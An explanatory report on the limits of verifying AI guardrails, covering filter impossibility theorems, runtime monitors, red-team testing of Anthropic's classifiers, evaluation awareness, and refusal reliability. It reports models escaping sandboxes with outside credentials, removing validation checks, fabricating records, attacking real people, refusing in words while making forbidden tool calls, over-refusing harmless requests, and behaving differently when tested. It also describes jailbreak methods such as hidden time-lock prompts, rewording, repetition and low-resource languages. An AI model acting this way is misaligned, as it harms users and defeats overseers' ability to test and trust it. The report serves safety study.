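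*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on this work and has the same problem. The paper proves that, beyond some level of complexity, no formal system can establish both that an interaction complies with a policy and that it is that complex. It concludes that no verifier can certify all the complex interactions that comply. But a verifier may be able to prove that an interaction complies without being able to prove how complex it is. For example, if the rule is that a string of 0s and 1s must begin with a 0, half of all strings comply, and a verifier can certify any of them by reading the first digit, however complex the string is.

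Nobody appears to have published a criticism of Vassilev's proof by early December 2026. His broader conclusion is partly right for a different reason, because the theorem of Amer and colleagues rules out perfect guards for some policies, but not all. The theorem also does not show that an attacker can break any given system. NIST recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating guardrails when one is found, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. This advice is sensible, and the long record of successful attacks is enough to justify it without an argument from Gödel.

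### Filters that must be cheaper than the model

Even where an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that an input filter much faster than the model it protects can fail in principle.

Ball and colleagues' construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time. An attacker seals a harmful request this way and hides it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The large model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.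 Ball and colleagues also show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even much slower filters fail.

They prove that some models defeat every fast filter. They build such a model for the purpose and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem does not show that any model on sale behaves this way. Real attacks sometimes use a similar gap between filter and model. Vassilev describes one in which the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters and includes instructions for reading it. A filter that looks for the word would miss it, but the model can follow the instructions.

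Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. However, they construct the standard of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard. The result is relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text.

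They go on to argue that filters outside the model cannot provide safety. The theorems do not support a conclusion this broad, because a company needs a filter for its own model and the theorems do not cover every model. The theorems do give customers a reason to distrust a supplier who claims that a small filter will catch anything a much more capable model can understand.

### What can still be proved

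The theorem about exact guards assumes that a model can produce text of any length. Real models have a length limit, so the number of forbidden outputs is finite and a guard could in principle look each one up in a table. This is impractical because, even with just 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible texts of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Amer and colleagues add that no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit if the policy is undecidable.

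Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents. Checking whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program becomes possible if the agent has limited memory, its tools have time limits, and the list of dangerous programs is decidable. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for those.

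Restricting the programs is more practical. If each program that a model may submit is certain to stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a guard can run it in isolation and check what it does. A guard can also admit only programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system such as Linux. The drawback is that the guard rejects some safe programs. In tests on toy machines, a crude rule that admitted only machines containing no forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. This may be acceptable if the guard still admits the programs a business needs.

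The most useful guarantee for agents comes from monitoring actions instead of judging text. Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which examines a program before it runs, from a monitor, which observes the program's actions while it runs and can stop it before each one. In the earlier example of a program that runs P and then deletes the database, no guard can always determine from the text whether the deletion will happen. A monitor can wait until the program tries to delete the database and stop it then. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if the forbidden actions are on a definite list, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one in time.

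*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) distinguishes the rules that can be enforced exactly from those that can't, for an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A gate that checks each tool call can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to any one person, because it only has to keep a running total. It can also exactly enforce a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against sending personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a person or system to recognise personal information, and either will make mistakes. The same problem arises if the forbidden action is handing over text with a certain meaning, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivery, as a guard does.

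The three conditions can also fail in less obvious ways. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools offers little protection once it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code the agent gives it. The agent can then run a forbidden program while calling only an approved tool. For the guarantee to hold, the monitor would have to watch both which tool the agent called and what the code does to files and networks.

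Developers have begun to build such gates. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules for tool calls, checks the rules in advance, and then enforces them without calling a model again. Each decision took about 3 millionths of a second on average. When a language model enforced the policy instead, it had to be called 347 times over 250 simulated tasks, and the agents' success rate did not differ significantly between the two methods.

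The weak point is translating the written policy into rules. Given the same policy, a small model produced 10 rules and a more powerful one produced 14. Proofs about either set would not show whether the rules match what the policy's writers meant. A person still has to check them against the policy, though 14 explicit rules are much easier to review than a language model's behaviour.

An exact rule can also fail because the software around it breaks. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are simple functions that allow or reject a call based on the tool, its inputs and the current state of the database. They fail open, which means that a call goes through if its gate crashes, and a proof about the gate's logic would not cover that case.

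Companies can word their rules to make proof easier. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as calling an audit function before it changes any file. A finite record can show that the program did this, and nothing it does later can undo it.

### Why the theorems give no error rate

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. If it is wrong about every text longer than a billion characters, for example, its users may never see an error. The impossibility theorems apply to all possible texts, while the error rate depends on which texts people and models actually produce.

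Amer and colleagues prove that a guard can have a very low error rate in ordinary use even if its policy is undecidable. If a list of common outputs covers 99.9% of what a model produces, and each is correctly labelled as forbidden or permitted, then a guard that passes only the permitted outputs on the list lets no forbidden output through and wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand. No algorithm can label every possible list correctly, so the proof doesn't show how to build such a guard, but it does show that undecidability doesn't imply a high error rate. A guard for a decidable policy can still have a high error rate, because an engineer can write a bad filter for an easy rule.

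Averages can mislead in the other direction when some users are attackers. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, and attackers get a forbidden output past the guard half the time, then at least one use in 2,000 ends in a forbidden output, however well the guard handles everyone else's requests. Amer and colleagues therefore advise regulators to set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker, rather than demand that a system never produce a kind of content defined by its meaning.

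Testing is the way to measure that rate, but Ray identifies a complication for agents. When a guard blocks an action, the agent may try something else, so the guard changes the behaviour it has to judge. The agents in *NOMOS* made new plans after each refusal, and sometimes attempted several forbidden calls in a single task. Logs from an agent that ran without a guard may therefore poorly predict how often the guard will fail once it is switched on.

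## How much can testing before release establish?

The theorems do not establish the error rate, so developers estimate it by testing. A tester runs some requests that the guardrail should block and some that it should allow through the system. This gives a miss rate for the forbidden requests and a false alarm rate for the permitted ones, and a buyer needs both figures. Many filters give each text a score and block anything above a threshold, so a developer can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this also increases false alarms.

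Both rates also depend on which requests the tester picks and which of them the tester counts as forbidden. They depend, too, on how a person or another model judges the replies, and judging is hard when a reply opens with a refusal but then helps anyway.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and the guardrail never fails. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault may not have come up. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

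If the guardrail fails with probability p in each conversation, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean run has a 5% chance when (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the tests would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

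If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million similar conversations a day could therefore still have up to 30,000 failures a day, though the real number may be much lower, or zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The limit applies only to the kind of conversation tested. If all 10,000 tests were forbidden requests, and one real conversation in a thousand contains such a request, the same arithmetic allows 30 misses a day instead of 30,000. A grader that overlooks half of all failures doubles the limit. If a tester writes 100 requests and rewords each one 100 times, and all the versions of a request pass or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent tests and the limit rises to 3%.

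### A test of Anthropic's weapons filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed evaluation of its own safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each filter is a classifier, a trained model like Llama Guard. Anthropic generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content.

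The original design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the user's request and the model's reply separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. Anthropic's "exchange" filter therefore reads the reply together with the request. This takes more computation, so a two-stage version runs a smaller classifier first and sends the exchange filter only what that classifier flags, about a tenth of traffic. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation.

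Anthropic offered outside testers rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round, to break each filter. The testers received eight questions about such weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Other AI models graded the answers against lists of points taken from an unguarded model's replies. An attack counted as high-risk if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model on more than five of the eight questions.

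| Filter | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, original = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final filter and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours. No attack succeeded on all eight questions, but under Anthropic's definition the high-risk one must have worked on six or seven.

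To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the final filter in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged one query in 2,000. The rate of false alarms is at most that, and presumably lower, since some flags were probably correct. The evaluation doesn't give a rate for misses in real traffic, which would require someone to examine the conversations the filter passed. The closest evidence comes from a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose work was not used to train the filters. The best probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of these attacks, though Cunningham and colleagues note that their method may underestimate the rate.

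The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few attacks. If the final filter were no better than the original, they would still have found one attack or none about one time in seven. The three newer filters together let through eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, and a difference that large from the original would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. So the redesign probably helped, although Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the reward scheme partway through.

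Most of the reported drop in refusals came from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final filter's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### Real users and attackers

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations come from the same pool as the real ones. Cunningham and colleagues set both the original filter and the exchange filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations. In their first week on Anthropic's traffic, the original refused 0.073% and the exchange filter 0.038%. Two filters with the same refusal rate in testing differed by almost a factor of two in use. They ran on different Claude models, so part of the gap may come from differences between the users. Both filters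 refused less often than in testing, which was a welcome change, but a similar shift in the miss rate would be much harder to notice because a user who gets a forbidden answer has little reason to report it.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the arithmetic because they search for failures. The one high-risk attack on the final filter took 198,000 attempts to find, but anyone who learns it can reuse it immediately. The number of attacks found per attempt therefore indicates how hard they were to find, but can't be used to estimate how often the filter will fail once someone has found one.

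More skilled attackers may also find holes that others missed. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but experts working outside the reward scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even 1,736 hours of testing is modest for a public service, since ten thousand people trying for 11 minutes each would exceed it.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a broader sample, covering two years of research on more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also states that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.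 Hours of expert effort are a better unit than a percentage for this kind of test because they show how much work an attacker would have to do.

### Longer conversations and newer versions

If the 10,000 clean tests were single questions with single answers, the 0.03% limit applies to each exchange. A conversation of 100 exchanges could then fail up to 3% of the time if the exchanges were independent. In practice each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so the figure could be higher or lower.

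A model can behave differently when the text is longer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. A test on short texts would therefore have overestimated their ability on long ones. Published tests often stop well short of such lengths. Cunningham and colleagues cut their stored attacks to 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words, so their 1.4% figure doesn't cover longer attacks. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still listed longer interactions among the areas where the company was expanding its tests.

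A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for 5.1. In early testing, the new model's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests, with drops of 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean most of the requests no longer blocked had been false alarms. A block rate that a customer measured in October would have been more than double the actual rate by mid-November. The customer could not have told from the block rate alone whether the filter had become more accurate or just less strict.

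A model may change while its name stays the same. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI tested the hacking ability of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. A difference of that size in so few attempts could easily be luck, but the later version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one never had. If a company puts a more capable model behind an unchanged filter, each request the filter wrongly lets through may do more harm.

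Testers may also have examined a different set-up from the one customers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a result for one need not hold for the other. In a post on security incidents during its tests, Anthropic says that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the filters that ship with released models. These evaluations provide evidence about the model, but a guardrail test needs the filters switched on. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attackers through even when the classifier was sound.

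Outside testers don't get to test every version before release. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 in advance, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), although AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2.

### When a model recognises a test

A permission check gives the same answer in a test as in real use, but a language model may not, because it can recognize signs of a test and reply differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and often detect it in the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

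In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to AISI's December 2026 report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网).

The 96% counts cases in which the possibility came up. In some of them the model may have dismissed it, or acted as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored highly in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude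 Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader cannot correct for the effect.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, but in 96% of them the model writes that it may be in a test. If the model might behave differently when it suspects nothing, the other 400 tests are the best guide to ordinary use. For those, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times the limit from all 10,000. Even this limit is optimistic, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

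In one study, OpenAI found that models behaved worse under test than in use, contrary to the natural worry that they behave better when tested. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

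Wrong guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took a genuine warning for an attacker's trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study is good evidence that developers can't simply assume test scores are too high and mark them down.

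Models' awareness of being tested also makes claims of progress harder to assess. During an AISI test in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same improvement.

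When a model suspects that it is being tested, a failure is easier to interpret than a pass and deserves more weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

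More realistic tests would help. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them, while another model simulates the responses of any software tools. But an inconsistency in a simulated response can reveal the test, and newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Training may add to the problem. In research on o3 and its successors, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during some of the training meant to improve the models' abilities.

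### What test results can support

Comparing two versions of a model on the same test requires fewer assumptions than predicting a failure rate, because many of the test's flaws affect both scores. Anthropic used a deliberately weakened sandbox to test several models on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Chance cannot explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but it could explain the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

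Such a comparison still depends on the models reacting to being tested in the same way. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, so some of its improvement may not carry over to real use. OpenAI's study is mildly reassuring because, although its models behaved differently in the test and in production, those with better test scores tended to do better in production too.

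Testing provides its strongest evidence when it finds a failure, because one confirmed case shows that a guardrail can fail. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to vary tasks and look for misconduct. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks these findings and turns some of them into fixed tests for later models. Anthropic likewise built its exchange filter in response to attacks that had got past the original.

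A developer can also put a numerical limit on errors if it states the conditions. It might report that in June, version 5 of its assistant, with version 12 of the filter on, blocked all 10,000 forbidden requests in a random sample of May's traffic. With 95% confidence, this combination misses fewer than 0.03% of such requests. A customer could use that result to estimate the chance that the system would miss a similar request in June. It would be much less useful for predicting how the system would handle an attacker's request or how a later version of the filter would perform.

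## What does a model's refusal prove?

People who want to check a guardrail themselves often ask for something forbidden and see whether the system declines. A refusal shows that one version of the system, with that day's settings, declined one wording on one occasion. Companies publish totals or rates of such refusals. These can be good evidence of how a system tends to behave, but only if somebody chose the requests well and checked what else the system did.

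### The same request, asked differently

A small change in wording can stop a model from refusing. In an example from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a model refused on safety grounds to explain how to erase evidence from a crime scene. When the question was about getting rid of "the stuff at the place" before unnamed people came, the model only asked what the user meant.

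Changing what the user wants has a larger effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 requests that commercial models sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. That may be the right behaviour, since explaining how a fraud works is often harmless, but it means that a model that refuses one request may still answer others on the same topic.

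Repeating a refused request word for word can also produce an answer. *The Instability of Safety* tested four small open models with a common grader and found that decisions changed across 20 runs for between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, decisions changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, although grading errors account for some of these changes. Decisions on requests for copyrighted text were unstable 89% of the time, while decisions on all 15 prompts about self-harm were stable.

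Larger commercial models seem more consistent. Jordan took prompts that six of them had refused, leaving out the plainly harmful ones, and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15% of the prompts got both refusals and answers. These figures are rough, because the range rose to between 22% and 35% under a looser rule for replies on which the graders disagreed.

If a model answers a forbidden request only 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers put 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each without trying to trick it. They read the replies by hand and found that the model had answered about 42% of the requests at least once.

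Refusals also carry over poorly between languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four older open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of them in English and 5% to 60% in Somali. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that in less widely used languages, a model's internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model answered both.

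A low harm score in another language can also reflect a model's weaker ability rather than its safety. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that translated role-play attacks drew less harmful replies than the English originals, even when the models did not refuse. The paper's explanation is that the models followed the long role-plays less competently. If so, the apparent safety could disappear as models improve in a language such as Bengali.

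A model's replies may also become less safe when a user keeps pressing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim while another copy replied. Across three open models and two opening requests, a single automated classifier rated 85% to 100% of first replies safe. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only two requests and no human checked the classifier's ratings.

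*TAF-MED* (2026), a larger study of people who say they intend to treat themselves, supports the direction of the result. It ran 4,000 three-turn medical conversations. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe reply, 61% later included unsafe guidance. The figure was 24% for Grok 4.3 and 96% for the worst model, so a safe first reply was much stronger evidence of later safety for some models than for others.

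A refusal can change how a model responds to the next request. Jordan asked models to name, for example, the worst institution of a given kind. Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of the time when this was the first question, but 66% of the time after it had refused a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. These results don't show that the method would elicit weapons advice, because the questions asked only for opinions and Opus 5 showed no such increase on refused requests from public benchmarks.

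### The missing denominator

Suppose a provider reports that its assistant refused 9,900 requests last month. The number fits very different situations.

| Forbidden requests received | Forbidden requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Forbidden requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

A reader who has only the total can't tell these months apart. Signing each refusal so that nobody could alter it later wouldn't help, because the answered requests would still be missing. The total can even rise when a guardrail fails, since an attacker who gets nine refusals and then an answer adds nine to the count.

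A refusal rate is better than a total, but whoever picks the requests has a large influence on it. A system that refuses all 9,800 crude requests in a test but only half of the 200 carefully worded ones has a refusal rate of 99%. If the developer adds another 90,000 crude requests and the system refuses them all, the rate rises to 99.9% with no change to the system.

Published benchmarks show this effect on a smaller scale. Jordan put 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models. Opus 5 wrote refusals to 81% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 60% of those in HarmBench. Anthropic's filter stopped another 16% and 35%, respectively, before the model finished a reply. Counting both kinds of refusal, the rates were 97% and 94%, a gap of 3 points instead of 21. The written refusals alone might have suggested that HarmBench had found a serious weakness.

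Blocking harmless requests can make these numbers look better. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of HarmBench, but also 45% of FalseReject, a collection of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Across all ten collections, more than half of Opus 5's refusals, including filter blocks, were of prompts the benchmarks' makers had labelled harmless. This is partly because the collections contain far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. A company's own traffic is likely to contain an even higher share of harmless requests, so its refusals could be largely false alarms.

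The problem extends to agents. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that averaged about 15 turns and recorded both correct and wrong refusals. Mistral Large 3 had a correct-refusal rate of 12% and an over-refusal rate of 33%. It often refused when it should not have, and still completed many prohibited actions.

Older tests for false alarms are now too easy to be very useful. XSTest, a 2023 collection of harmless prompts that look alarming, was once a standard check, but all six of Jordan's models refused less than 3% of it. Their refusal rates on FalseReject ranged from 15% to 45%, so that collection still distinguishes between models.

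### Declining in words and acting anyway

An agent can write "I can't help with that" after using a tool to do part of what the user asked. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for fields such as finance, education and pharmaceuticals. The tools returned made-up personal data. In most runs, a user asked for something the agent should not do, often with a jailbreak. Software checked the final reply for a refusal and the tool calls for forbidden actions.

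Of 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 involved such requests, and the rest were legitimate requests for comparison. Even under the cautious system prompt, which told the model to verify that each action was authorised, 219 runs (about 5%) contained both a refusal in the reply and a forbidden tool call. As a share of refusals under that prompt, these runs ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged the use of tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 replies but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. The share for Claude was 7%.

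Some of these cases are milder than they sound. The software scored the reply given after the tool calls ended, so a model might have opened a patient's record, noticed it was confidential and declined to pass it on. In a third of the runs, a control blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, which may have prompted some of the refusals. The study counts the attempt in either case. It therefore shows that GPT-5.2's refusals were poor evidence that the model had left forbidden data alone, but not that 79% of them concealed a completed harmful task.

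In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal in ordinary chat predicts what a model will do once it has tools. They gave five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools, in separate runs. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the run with tools. The requests in those runs named the tools explicitly, so part of the difference may come from the wording.

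The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, partly reflects how rarely the model uses tools at all. It called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern among their six models, which had similar rates of unsafe behaviour once they used a tool.

A test of an agent has to examine what the agent did with its tools. Asif and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if the policy prohibited the action and the agent did not carry it out. They check whether the agent carried it out by examining the tool calls that ran and the resulting changes to the simulated files, messages and accounts.

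### Telling a refusal from an answer

Even in plain chat, somebody has to decide which replies count as refusals. Many early tests searched for phrases such as "I cannot". In Jordan's tests, that method gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5 across all prompts. Two AI judges that read the replies put the rates at 20.9% for GPT-5 mini and 11.5% for Opus 5. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to decline in conversational wording that the phrase list misses.

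A reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless to an attacker. On repeated requests, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an attack success rate of 100% when replies were checked for refusal phrases and 42% when they were read manually. Some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent or didn't answer the question.

Current graders judge a reply by its content. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested instructions as compliance, and an on-topic reply without usable details as a refusal. StrongREJECT (2024) helped establish this approach by grading how useful the harmful help was. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) goes further by scoring endorsement of a harmful act separately from help with it. A reply that condemns burglary and then explains how to open a particular lock would score low for endorsement and high for help.

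Graders also need to distinguish unwillingness from inability. A model may decline to delete a database only because it has no tool to do it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such a reply as a refusal only if the model also objects to the request as harmful or disallowed. This is sensible, because a reply that cites only missing tools is no evidence that the model would refuse if it had them.

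Automated graders tend to fail on the replies that matter most, those in which an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight graders over the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under attack. The graders disagreed on only 112 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 attacks that human reviewers had judged successful. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader, compared with 4.6% for the human reviewers.

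*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,442 human-verified labels from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Jordan's judges did much better on more ordinary prompts. When they agreed with each other about a reply, they matched a human reader 91% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found AI judges less reliable on financial advice than on violence, so a bank can't assume that a grader that did well on requests about bombs will do as well on financial advice.

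### Asking the model

After a refusal, a user can ask the model why it declined, and the answer has some connection to what happens inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers directly altered models' internal activity. Strengthening a pattern linked to missing knowledge led to more refusals that cited uncertainty, and strengthening one linked to safety led to more that cited harm.

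But many refusals come with no reason, including 92% of GPT-4o's in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), though newer models gave reasons more often. In Jordan's tests, half of Opus 5's refusals came from the filter rather than the model, so any explanation the model gave for one of those would be a guess.

Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour appear to conflict. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then made the request in a fresh conversation. The models predicted correctly 80% to 96% of the time, but only 56% to 79% of the time for requests they refused inconsistently. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means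 no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Models' responses to Gondil's requests were easier to predict. Two thirds of the requests came from harm levels that models almost never refused, and a sixth were clearly harmful. Assuming that models refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests, anyone who predicted a refusal for the two highest levels and an answer for everything else would have been right about 93% of the time. High accuracy on this set therefore requires little knowledge of any particular model.

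Blandfort and Pawar tested that possibility. When they showed models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seemed to draw on general knowledge of AI assistants. They also gave estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about them. A model's statement that it would refuse is therefore weak evidence that it will, especially in borderline cases.

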